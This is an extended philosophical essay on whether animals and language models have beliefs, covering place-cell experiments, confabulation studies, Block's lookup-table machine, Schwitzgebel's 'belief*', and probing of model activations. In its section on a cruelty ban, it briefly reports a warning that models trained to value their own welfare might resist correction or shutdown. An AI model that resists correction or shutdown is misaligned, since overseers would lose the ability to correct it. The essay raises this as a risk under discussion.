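Anderson's problem arises when psychologists have only behaviour to go on, but neuroscientists can now also record brain activity. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when an animal is in a particular place. An observer who knows which cells go with which places can use their activity to work out where a rat is.

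In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) used this to let rats act through their place cells. A rat ran on a large ball surrounded by a screen showing a square arena, and collected a reward each time it reached a marker. After about 40 minutes, the researchers had enough recordings to train a computer to translate the rat's brain activity into a position. They then disconnected the ball, so running no longer moved the rat through the arena.

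In one task, the computer moved the rat's own viewpoint towards whatever position its brain activity indicated. Three rats reached the markers in about 15 seconds on average, compared with 7 when they could run. The same paths would have taken far longer to reach markers placed at random, so the rats were not just wandering. In another task, the rat stayed at the centre while its brain activity moved an object, and it earned a reward for as long as the object touched the marker. The rats moved the object to the marker and kept it there, sometimes without moving the ball for up to 44 seconds. A fourth rat failed at both tasks.

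*Rats have an imagination, new research suggests*, an announcement from Janelia, where the work was done, quotes one of the researchers as saying that rats learn to "think about that place". A behaviourist can say more soberly that patterns of brain activity with good consequences became more frequent, just as lever-pressing does. Skinner never claimed that only movements could be reinforced. But the marker kept moving to new places and the rats needed few sessions, so they probably did not learn a separate pattern for each place by trial and error. They seem to have drawn on what they had learned about the arena by running around it.

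The rats could also correct themselves as they went, because the screen showed their view of the arena changing as they moved through it, and two of the three could see the object moving. Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, removed this visual feedback. Six rats explored a Y-shaped maze and then had to stay near its centre. When their place cells represented the far end of one arm, which they could not see from there, a tone sounded and they could collect a reward. Activity for the target end became about twice as common as in sessions that rewarded head turns, while activity for the near part of the same arm did not increase. In most cases the activity jumped straight to the far end without passing through the places between.

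In both studies the researchers' computer read the place cells, so a sceptic could doubt that the code means anything to the rat. Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues answered this doubt in 2015 with an experiment on sleeping mice. Whenever a certain place cell fired during sleep, they stimulated a part of the mouse's brain that makes an experience rewarding. When the mouse woke up, it headed for the place that went with that cell. The mouse had been elsewhere when it received the reward, so only the cell's activity linked the reward to that place. This is the best evidence in this section for a mental representation. The activity stood for an absent place and later guided the mouse to it, without needing the little man Skinner mocked, who looks at a copy inside the head.

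### Reasons that people make up

People often don't know what guided their behaviour, though one might expect them to if their own inner states guided it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. Asked for their reasons, people mentioned the knit or the feel of the material. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

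Nisbett and Wilson also asked people who had only heard about some of their experiments what would have influenced a participant. These people gave much the same answers as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as they would a stranger's, by applying a shared theory about what makes people do things. This is close to what Churchland said about introspection. It also fits Skinner's view that other people can teach us only a crude vocabulary for what goes on inside us.

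The stocking study is less clear than it looks. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right. If each new pair seemed as good as the last, they may have chosen the pair they had just handled. Position would then have affected only the order in which they compared the pairs, and a shopper who said she had gone by the feel of the material would not have been entirely wrong.

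The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by making sure that the reasons were false. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but on some trials he used a conjuror's trick to hand over the other one. People noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent counting those they later said they had suspected. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made. One man who had picked an unsmiling woman without earrings said that he liked the other woman's earrings. People's explanations for the swapped photographs were about as detailed and confident as those for their real choices.

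The British cognitive scientist Nick Chater generalizes from results like these in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no store of beliefs and motives to look up. In his view, when asked what they believe or why they acted, people improvise an answer from memories of what they have said and done before, and mistake it for a report of something already in their minds. He compares them to Anna Karenina. Readers can argue about why she threw herself under the train, but there are no facts about her beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks there is often no hidden fact about our own motives either.

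However, errors about one's reasons don't show that there were none. A man who says he chose a face for its earrings is wrong because he had pointed to the other face, and presumably something about that face had attracted him. The experiment could not have caught him out if he had never had a preference. A motorist may likewise give a completely false account of why her car broke down, but the car still broke down for a reason. (Language models also give false explanations of their answers, though some process produced each answer.)

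Chater could accept that something in the brain produced the choice but deny that it was anything like a belief or a motive. This is plausible for a preference between two strangers' faces, which may have lasted only a few seconds. Later work in the same laboratory suggests that made-up reasons can even create an attitude. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who had defended a political opinion they had not expressed moved towards that opinion, and that some of the change remained a week later. But Mary gives the same answer on Monday and Friday when asked which street she lives in, and she walks there every evening unprompted. Chater attributes such consistency to traces of earlier thoughts. A dispositionalist would say that Mary believes she lives there if those traces reliably make her say so, act on it and reason from it, even if she constructs each answer afresh.

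### Memory, attention and emotion in the brain

Everyday words might name real inner causes but group them badly. "Memory" is an example. In 1953 surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form hardly any new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he could still learn to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He got better each day, though he did not remember having done it before. So "memory" covers at least two abilities that depend on different parts of the brain.

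Brain research also links abilities that everyday psychology treats as separate. In 2007 Demis Hassabis, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues asked patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a beach. Most produced only disconnected fragments. Remembering last summer and imagining next summer seem to depend on many of the same brain processes.

Brain damage can remove some kinds of fear and leave others. A woman known as S.M., who has lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain, handles snakes calmly and is not frightened by horror films. But she panicked when Justin Feinstein and colleagues had her breathe air rich in carbon dioxide in a 2013 study. *No One Knows What Attention Is*, a 2019 paper by Bernhard Hommel and colleagues, argues that psychologists use the word "attention" for so many different things that it no longer explains any of them.

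In 2021, Elizabeth Beam and colleagues tested the usual mental categories against nearly 20,000 brain-imaging articles. A computer grouped brain regions with the words that tended to appear alongside them, and the researchers compared these groups with standard frameworks drawn up by experts in neuroscience and psychiatry. The computer's groups better matched the links between words and regions in articles that had not been used to form them. The words still came from psychologists, who had chosen what to study, so the method could improve on the existing vocabulary but still depended on it.

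More recent work revises these categories without giving them up. Coulter and colleagues separate remembering a place from seeing a cue to it and from acting on the memory, which most animal experiments do not distinguish. They also found that the remote activity mostly occurred in a brain state that earlier work had not linked with it. *Tell me why* proposes adding *why* an event mattered to the usual definition of memory for events, which covers what happened, where and when. Tümkaya, who reads the classic eliminativists as reformers of psychological concepts, could cite both as examples. Neither paper gives any reason to think that nobody remembers anything. Like "metal" in modern chemistry, the category of memory seems to have survived with new divisions and some changes at the edges.

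A poor match with brain regions is weak evidence against a mental category, because the members of a real category need not share any physical property. Payments, for example, don't. Psychologists would have a stronger reason to drop "attention" if knowing that someone was attending to one thing didn't help them predict how she would do on another task.

### From place codes to beliefs

Place cells meet some of Fodor's requirements for belief. Their activity is about a place, at least on accounts like Dretske's, and it has effects. But the same activity occurs when a rat is at the marker and when it is at the centre of the arena moving an object to the marker. If the activity were the belief "I am at the marker", the rat would have had a false belief for as long as it held the object there, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it did. To be a belief, a representation must also play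 a certain part in what the animal does, and the experiments with place cells have not yet identified what gives it that part.

Desire raises the same problem. De Lavilléon's mouse went to a place after the neural code for that place had been paired with reward. One could say that the mouse wanted to be there, that it believed something good was there, or that the code had simply become attractive. Everyday psychology treats these as different explanations, but the experiment does not distinguish between them.

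Mary's expectation of rain is even less like anything in these studies. It is about tomorrow as well as a place, she can deny or doubt it, and it bears on the washing, the fence and the umbrella. Philosophers can therefore accept every result and still disagree about her. A realist will expect neuroscientists to find richer representations that play the role of beliefs. Churchland always expected the brain to represent the world, though not in sentences, and could welcome place cells as a first step towards replacing the concept of belief. Schwitzgebel, who thinks that believing consists in having certain dispositions, can treat place cells as machinery that helps to produce them.

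Further experiments could narrow the disagreement. According to everyday psychology, the same belief will lead to different acts when combined with different desires. Suppose researchers could use place cells to give a sleeping mouse the information that a certain corner has water. If the mouse went to that corner when it was thirsty, ignored it when it was not, and avoided it after learning that the water made it ill, the altered state would be doing much of what Fodor and Lewis say a belief does.

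## What each view requires of a machine that has beliefs

Engineers can inspect and change a computer's internals far more easily than neuroscientists can change what a mouse knows about water. But to find out whether a computer believes anything, engineers first have to decide what to look for, and philosophers disagree about that as much for machines as for Mary.

### Skinner on thinking machines

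Skinner wrote in the last chapter of *Contingencies of Reinforcement* that "the real question is not whether machines think but whether men do". Computers had by then begun to play chess and prove theorems. He meant that thinking is as mysterious in people as in computers, and that the way to understand it in both cases is to find out what has shaped the behaviour.

Critics at the time complained that computers only followed rules and had no intuition or purpose of their own. Skinner replied that people often do the same. Suppose two men walk the same route from Grand Central Terminal to Central Park. One knows New York and the other follows a map. The first is satisfied with each turn because it brings him closer to the park, the second because it agrees with the map. A chess program is like the man with the map, because it follows rules that programmers drew from the experience of human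 players. But engineers had also built machines that repeated a response more often when a certain consequence followed it. Skinner was willing to call the behaviour of these machines purposeful and meaningful, and also original, because the designer might not have foreseen it.

The same reasoning applies to a *large language model*, an AI system that developers train on a great deal of text to predict and produce text. They usually train it further to act as an assistant, partly by rewarding its better answers. Skinner would not have explained those answers by the model's beliefs, just as he did not explain people's answers by theirs.

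He did allow one difference, which he called "componentry". A man who feels pain is responding to the state of a human body, whereas a machine that responded to its own parts could feel only the state of a machine. To have human feelings, it would have to be built like a human being. This shows only that a machine's feelings, if it had any, would be unlike ours, not that it has none.

Skinner's example of a recorded weather forecast is more useful for the question of belief. The recording predicts six to eight inches of snow, and a caller wonders whether that includes the snow already on the ground. She cannot find out from the recording, nor could she from an operator who was just reading the forecast aloud. Skinner said the caller is missing the other behaviour that normally goes with such a remark. Someone who really expects snow can answer questions about it, and will probably put the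 car in the garage.

### A robot looks for the pills

Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that helps nurses. It leaves a patient's pills in the second drawer on the left, and someone moves them while it is away. The next day, when the pills are due, the robot returns to the same drawer. This is the test with Maxi's chocolate, except that a robot replaces Maxi, and it is natural to say that the robot thinks the pills are in the drawer. Philosophers with different views of belief would need to know different things about the robot before agreeing that this is literally true.

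| View | What would settle whether the robot believes the pills are there |
|---|---|
| Representational realism | Whether it has an inner state that stands for the pills being in the drawer and guides what it does |
| Eliminativism | Whether anything inside it comes close to fitting everyday psychology |
| Interpretationism | Whether ascribing the belief makes the best sense of its behaviour as a whole |
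| Dispositionalism | What it would do and conclude in many other situations and, for Schwitzgebel, what it would feel |
| Fictionalism | Whether its behaviour makes it right to pretend that it has an inner note about the pills |

Going to the drawer is not enough for belief on any of these views. The robot might have a rule to drive to that drawer at eight o'clock, and would then go there even if it had just watched a nurse carry the pills away. The rule would predict its movements, so an interpretationist would gain nothing by mentioning beliefs. Schwitzgebel's robot also tells a nurse where the pills are if she asks. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether somebody has moved them, and it searches or calls for help instead of going to the patient without them.

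A realist would also want to know how the robot does this. Engineers might find that it steers and answers questions using a single record of where the pills are. If they changed the record to "third drawer", and the robot went to that drawer and told the nurse to look there, that would be good evidence of a belief as Fodor and Lewis understood it. If the robot instead kept one record for steering and another for talking, Lewis would have the same trouble finding a belief as he would if separate processes controlled Mary's words and actions.

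A consistent eliminativist might have to accept the odd conclusion that a suitably built robot would have beliefs although humans do not. Churchland doubted that neuroscientists would find anything like beliefs in human brains, but engineers could build a robot with separate beliefs and desires that combine as everyday psychology says they do.

Toon, a fictionalist, thinks that Ruth only pretends that John has an inner notebook, because no social convention gives meaning to anything in John's head. But a robot can contain a real notebook, a file of English sentences whose words have their ordinary meanings by convention, so what Ruth pretends about John would be literally true of such a robot.

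### Agents that keep notes in English

Researchers have already built software of this kind. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) calls such systems *language agents*. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Joon Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each villager was a program that stored its observations as English sentences, used a language model to pick out the important ones and draw general conclusions from them, and then wrote a plan for the day. One villager started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked them what they would like to do there.

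Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that most of the main theories of belief count this villager as a believer. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, for example, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The villager's party planning fits this account well. Interpretationists would also count it as a believer, because without the party its many conversations would have little in common. Its stored sentences meet Fodor's three conditions, since they can be true or false, they affect what it does, and they combine roughly as beliefs and desires should. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that the villager even has a language of thought, which is English.

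They find two kinds of exception. Some theories define belief by the details of human psychology, which a program may not share. Others, including Schwitzgebel's, make conscious experience part of believing, so an agent without any experience would be a borderline case.

But the stored sentences explain less than this argument suggests. The party planner acts as though it knows that people do not come to parties they have not heard about, but its file need not contain that sentence. Most of its general knowledge is in the language model, which does not store what it has learned as a list of sentences. The file may also contain sentences that have no effect, because the program does not select them as relevant. So we could not learn everything the villager believes by reading the file, and a realist would still have to look inside the language model.

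### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel proposes a way to talk about language models without first settling whether they are conscious. He introduces the term *belief\**, with an asterisk, for a state that has everything belief has except the conscious part. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets five conditions:

1. When someone asks directly, it would consistently answer that Paris is the capital, in those words or others.
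2. It would often say so, or say things consistent with it, when the fact is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It would rarely deny the fact, claim not to know it, or deny anything that obviously follows from it.
4. If the fact and its other beliefs\* obviously imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it would commonly write that too, or enter a state that makes it easier to write it later.
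5. These tendencies would be fairly stable unless someone gave it new evidence against the fact.

The fourth condition best distinguishes a belief\* from a memorised sentence. If a user says that she has just arrived in the French capital and asks how to get to the Louvre, a model that believes\* Paris is the capital should give her directions within Paris. Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves "often" and "rarely" vague, as we do when we call someone an extravert, and thinks an ascription need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. As with people, the conditions hold only when other things are equal, so a model can play a flat-earther at a user's request without losing its belief\* that the Earth is round.

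A model could meet all five conditions without being conscious. It would then be a perfect example of believing\*, but on Schwitzgebel's own theory it would be at best an in-between case of believing.

When he tested the conditions in March 2025, the models did well on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but badly elsewhere. ChatGPT 4.5 changed its answer on whether waffles are better than eggs. Asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered iron, then corrected this to cobalt in the same reply. Developers have since replaced both models, so these failures are not evidence about current systems. The waffle question was also a doubtful test, because plenty of people have no settled view on it.

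Schwitzgebel predicts that people will soon drop the asterisk. It is hard to pronounce, and a nurse who asks whether the robot "knows" where the pills are wants to find out whether it will go straight to them or have to search. He thinks the question of whether the robot *really* believes anything will eventually seem like "a philosopher's quibble".

He is probably right about the word. People say a ship sails from Southampton even if it has engines instead of sails. But a change in the meaning of "believe" would not show that robots had believed things all along in the older sense. Schwitzgebel accepts this, and expects people to keep arguing about consciousness using other words. Fodor's question about what is inside the robot would also remain.

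### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known objection to judging a mind by behaviour relies on an imaginary machine that Block describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was criticising the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Human judges are too easy to fool. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning them into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore left the judge out and asked whether a machine would be intelligent if it could reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

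Block imagined a huge team of programmers who write a sensible reply to every possible opening remark. They write a reply to everything the other person could say next, and continue until they have covered every conversation that fits into an hour. To keep the answers consistent, they might reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine only looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the wit in its replies came from the programmers.

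He compared it with a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. His play is brilliant, but it is no evidence that he is any good at chess.

Block was writing about intelligence, but his machine raises the same difficulty about belief. If programmed well, it would meet all five of Schwitzgebel's conditions for believing\* that Paris is the capital of France. Block also argued that the same method could control a robot, by listing a response to every possible series of sensor signals. Such a robot would go to the second drawer for the pills and be puzzled to find it empty, by looking up what to do.

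A rough calculation shows that nobody could build the table. If every remark is only ten words long and the judge uses only the thousand most common words, there are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible strings of words. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰ makes sense, that leaves 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible remarks. After two remarks from the judge there are 10²⁰ possible conversations, and after twenty there are 10²⁰⁰.

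The computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit vastly smaller than an atom. The table would not fit even with one entry in each of these cubes. McDermott allows longer remarks and a bigger vocabulary, so his own estimate is far larger, with more than 10³⁶⁷ possibilities for a single remark.

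Block knew that his machine was absurdly large, but replied that it could exist in a universe where matter was infinitely divisible. This is a fair reply to anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. But the machine's size matters to someone who uses behaviour as evidence of intelligence. In our universe, no machine can get through a long and varied conversation by looking up the whole of it, so one that replies sensibly throughout must be doing something else. A language model cannot have memorised every conversation it might have, though it may have memorised the answer to a popular riddle.

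The objection also affects some views more than others. A realist can say that the table has no separate state that concerns the pills, because the only thing that changes inside it is its place in the conversation. Schwitzgebel can say that the table presumably has no experiences and is therefore not a full believer. Someone who thinks behaviour alone settles the matter has to reject Block's verdict or find fault with the machine's behaviour. Hanoch Ben-Yami does the latter in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

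In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar thinks that a creature's beliefs are determined by how its brain's outputs depend on its inputs, whatever happens in between, so a brain that worked by lookup could have beliefs. Such a brain would be extremely wasteful, but warm-blooded animals also use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep their bodies at a workable temperature, and nobody denies that they do it. He also thinks it doesn't matter if someone wrote down the responses in advance, since he would still have had a mind if a demon had listed every possible state of his brain before he was born.

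The demon's list is harmless because Pelczar's brain does not use it. Pelczar then imagines that the demon consults the list and puts the brain into each new state, and claims that his own beliefs would survive this too. That is much less obvious, since the demon would now be causing the brain's changes of state.

McDermott's defence of the table is better. If scientists ever had a program that modelled a human mind, a computer could in principle convert it into a table, using rules that preserve what the program does. No team of writers would have to think of the replies. Anyone who thought that the original program had beliefs would need a reason to deny that the table has them. This weakens Block's claim that the table's intelligence must belong to its programmers, though it does not show that the table thinks.

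Block did not apply that claim to every machine. He said that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own however much she owes to her parents. Language models learn from examples and can answer questions that their developers never thought of, so they are not lookup tables in Block's sense. He has other reasons, concerning consciousness, to doubt that they have minds.

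### "It only predicts the next word"

Critics of language models often argue that their successes are shallow, or that facts about how they work leave no room for a mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine both arguments and find neither decisive. (Two of the four philosophers worked at Google, which makes language models.)

The charge that models are shallow rests on cases where a small change to a question makes them fail. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his son says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the user had changed the riddle so that the mother died. They seemed to be repeating a familiar answer without having taken in the question. But many people also answer "two" when asked how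 many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built the Ark, and we don't conclude that they cannot reason.

Other failures have causes unrelated to reasoning. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so the mistake was more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. Repeated failures can still be good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but one has to rule out explanations like these first.

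The other argument is that a model only predicts the next word, or only multiplies matrices, so there is no need to mention beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the mechanical explanation competes with the one that mentions beliefs, and is better. A complete account of Mary's neurons would not usually make people doubt that she expects rain. A model completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" predicts a word, but it may have to do some logic to get the word right. Matrix multiplication lies behind every answer a model gives, good or bad, so mentioning it does not help predict which answer will come next.

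They think the argument is stronger against consciousness. Developers train models on many human descriptions of pain and joy, which may be enough to explain why a model produces such descriptions, whether or not it feels anything. They therefore claim only that everyday practice gives us some reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models, provided we define these states undemandingly, as Fodor did. They think it gives us much less reason to ascribe consciousness.

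The everyday practice of attributing beliefs to machines is weak evidence that machines have them, as Weizenbaum's secretary showed, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that science could overrule it. Their case therefore depends mostly on whether models have inner states that meet Fodor's conditions, which can be established only by looking inside the models.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, is much more sceptical. He denies that language models have any stable representation of "common ground", the shared understanding of the world that a conversation depends on. He also argues that nobody can infer from a model's performance on some tests how it will do on others, because the only theory of a large network is a list of its billions of connection strengths. He compares the model to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a large table of unknown origin, and so may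 pass 120 tests and fail the next.

Worden is mainly concerned with safety, but if he is right, it is also hard to justify ascribing beliefs\* to a model, because to ascribe a belief\* is to predict what the model will do in cases that nobody has tested. His general argument, however, would also rule out predicting people. Nobody could predict Mary's behaviour from a list of the connections in her brain, yet her neighbour predicts it well from a few beliefs and desires. Experiments would have to show whether equally short descriptions work for a language model. His claim about common ground is more specific and could be more damaging. If a nurse told the robot that she had moved the pills, and it agreed and then forgot a minute later, it would lack the stable dispositions that a belief\* requires.

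### A ban on cruelty

These questions became practical in the autumn of 2026. That October, *Can AI 'feel' pain?* in Business Standard reported that the AI company Anthropic had announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases, and users may still lose their tempers, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. By December, according to TechSpot, he was calling the protection of models' welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models will be very hard to control if they are taught in training that their welfare matters.

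Whether cruelty can hurt a model depends on whether the model feels anything, which evidence about its beliefs does not settle. A robot could meet every condition for believing\* that the pills are in the drawer and feel nothing when kicked, and a newborn baby can feel pain without having beliefs about where things are. Block, who thinks a lookup table could behave like a person, is also cautious about machine feelings. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, talked to the company's language model LaMDA and decided it was sentient. As Pelczar recounts, Block responded that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to think this unimportant. His point is a reason for doubt, but it does not show that other systems feel nothing.

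Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not think the matter depends only on consciousness. On one popular theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If that is true, and a language agent can want things without being conscious, then frustrating its desires might be bad for it. The Smallville villager, for example, would be worse off if nobody came to its party. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the theory, or to say that only the desires of conscious beings count. But anyone who accepts the theory without that restriction has to care whether AI systems have desires as well as whether they have feelings.

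Suleyman's warning about control does not depend on whether models are conscious. A model that had learned to treat its own welfare as important might resist correction or shutdown, and a system without feelings could have the dispositions needed to do this. So he could be right both that models feel nothing and that training them to act as though they did is risky. Anthropic's ban, however, is a rule for users. A company could enforce such a rule without telling its models in training that their welfare matters, so the warning is a stronger objection to that kind of training than to the ban.

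## What experiments on language models show about their beliefs

Someone who runs an open language model can record every number it computes, change any of them, and ask the same question again with everything else the same. This makes the realist's claim that a belief is an inner state that helps cause behavior much easier to test than in animals. If the claim is right, researchers should be able to find such a state in a model that has beliefs, change it, and make the model talk and act as though it believed something else.

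The results show what direct evidence for inner beliefs would look like, and how well everyday psychology fits a system whose designers did not build it around beliefs and desires. They are about models, not Mary, whose brain is very different.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model breaks text into short pieces, usually words or parts of words, and passes them through dozens of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each piece. A *probe* is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to predict a property of the text from the activations alone, such as whether a sentence is true.

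Suppose a model computed only two numbers for each sentence, usually close to (3, 1) for true sentences and (1, 3) for false ones. The probe could subtract the second number from the first and classify the sentence as true if the result was positive. Real models compute thousands of numbers for each piece of text, but many probes do little more than multiply each number by a weight and add up the results.

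A successful probe shows that the activations carry information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and watch what the model does. In the example, adding (2, −2) to the numbers for a false sentence turns (1, 3) into (3, 1). If the model was relying on this difference, it should start treating the sentence as true.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes two early experiments of this kind. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that they could use probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations for a black piece on one square to those for a white piece, the network's moves fit the changed board. A year earlier, Kevin Meng and colleagues had edited a language model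 so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its travel advice for people who wanted to see the tower was then to fly to Rome. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", an edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who thought the tower was in Rome could complete that sentence too, so the edit seems to have created something narrower than a belief.

### What an inner state must do to count as a belief

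The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: what researchers read from the state should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the facts.
- *Coherence*: the state should respect logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true, and mark the negation of either as false.
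- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state in working out what to write.

Their example of use would suit Mary. Someone going out in the rain wants to stay dry and asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state.

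Use distinguishes a belief from mud on a doormat. Uniformity is harder to justify as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because it makes beliefs easier to find, and they accept that on many theories a believer needs no inner representation at all. Nobody knows whether Mary's brain stores facts about rain in the same way as facts about France, and we would still say she has beliefs if it didn't.

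More ambitiously, Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would list a model's propositional attitudes as it works. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then the judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move.

A list of active concepts would not be enough for this. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing the proposition that it should kill humans or that it should not. It also matters whether the model expects a proposition to be true or is trying to make it true. Current methods find concepts much more easily than whole propositions, and they hardly deal with goals. In 2024, however, Jiahai Feng and colleagues found how a model that has read several facts links Greg to Italy, and could then read off the proposition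 that Greg lives there. This fits Fodor's idea that thoughts have parts that can recombine, though the experiment covered only a small artificial world.

Chalmers thinks everyday terms such as "belief" may be too crude for a log, and he is willing to replace them with more general ones, which could apply even to a thermostat that registers 60 degrees and has a target of 70. Churchland could therefore welcome a successful log as a first version of the theory he hoped would replace folk psychology. Dennett could welcome it too, because the log might summarise what the model is doing without copying sentences stored inside it. A successful log would justify talk of models' goals and judgements without showing that Fodor was right about why such talk works.

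### Truth and negation

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected something that usually correlated with truth in the original sentences, perhaps whether a statement sounded familiar.

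Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did better later that year by using both positive and negative sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines their results and compares the probes with classifiers that use only the wording of a sentence. Probes trained on sentences about cities classified negated sentences about Spanish translations with accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 in two models, while wording alone gave 0.50, which is chance. However, probes trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" scored 0.07, far below chance, and 0.55 on "x is smaller than y". The wording classifier got every one of these sentences wrong, presumably because it had learned to label a sentence true whenever the bigger number came first, and the smaller model's probe seems to have made much the same mistake. These models met the standard of uniformity for some subjects but not for others.

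More recent work suggests that a probe can track what a model accepts even when this differs from the facts. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a probe to the model Qwen3-32B, then used it unchanged on several versions of the model, each trained to accept one description of AI users and reject three others. When the claims were negated, the probe's reading fell for the description a version accepted and rose for those it rejected, in all 12 cases that could be tested. Since different versions accepted different descriptions, the probe could not simply have been tracking the truth. This helps realists, whose view requires a state that true and false beliefs share.

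But a model can represent the truth and still give the wrong answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models before and after *post-training*, the training that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Probes could tell true negated statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. Before post-training, however, several models made little use of this information in their answers. Post-training corrected the answers, and by the middle layers the correction was in the activations for the words *after* the statement, where the model turns what it has read into a reply.

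On another task, post-training on average lowered models' sensitivity to the difference between human and AI writing. Laubrock asked models whether people or AI systems had written various German texts. The two kinds of text could be told apart with probes but not from the models' own answers. In pilot work, GPT-5.4 attributed at most 7 per cent of the chat messages it had written to an AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14 per cent. A small amount of extra training could also change a model's answers without improving its judgement in general. After training on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, one model judged newspaper and textbook passages better but got chat messages the wrong way round.

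These results fit dispositionalism best. If a model encodes the truth of a statement before post-training but does not answer accordingly, a dispositionalist would not say that it believes the statement, because it has no tendency to say it. Realists such as Fodor and Lewis can agree, because they hold that a state must also have the right effects to be a belief. An eliminativist will add that everyday psychology has no word for information that a system holds perfectly but does not use when asked about it. A follower of Skinner will point out that a few thousand training examples determined what the models said, but that account leaves out the probes' success, which shows that a model can still answer poorly when it already contains the information it needs to answer better.

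Researchers disagree about how common such gaps are. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), subtitled "Mostly Not", compares reading hidden states with a simpler method, which scores each answer to a multiple-choice question by the probability the model gives it.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists ask whether ascribing a belief helps to predict what a model will do, which can be tested without probes. Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas and asked them to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher result. They used 16 different prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision,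 such as whether to order a test or accept a bet.

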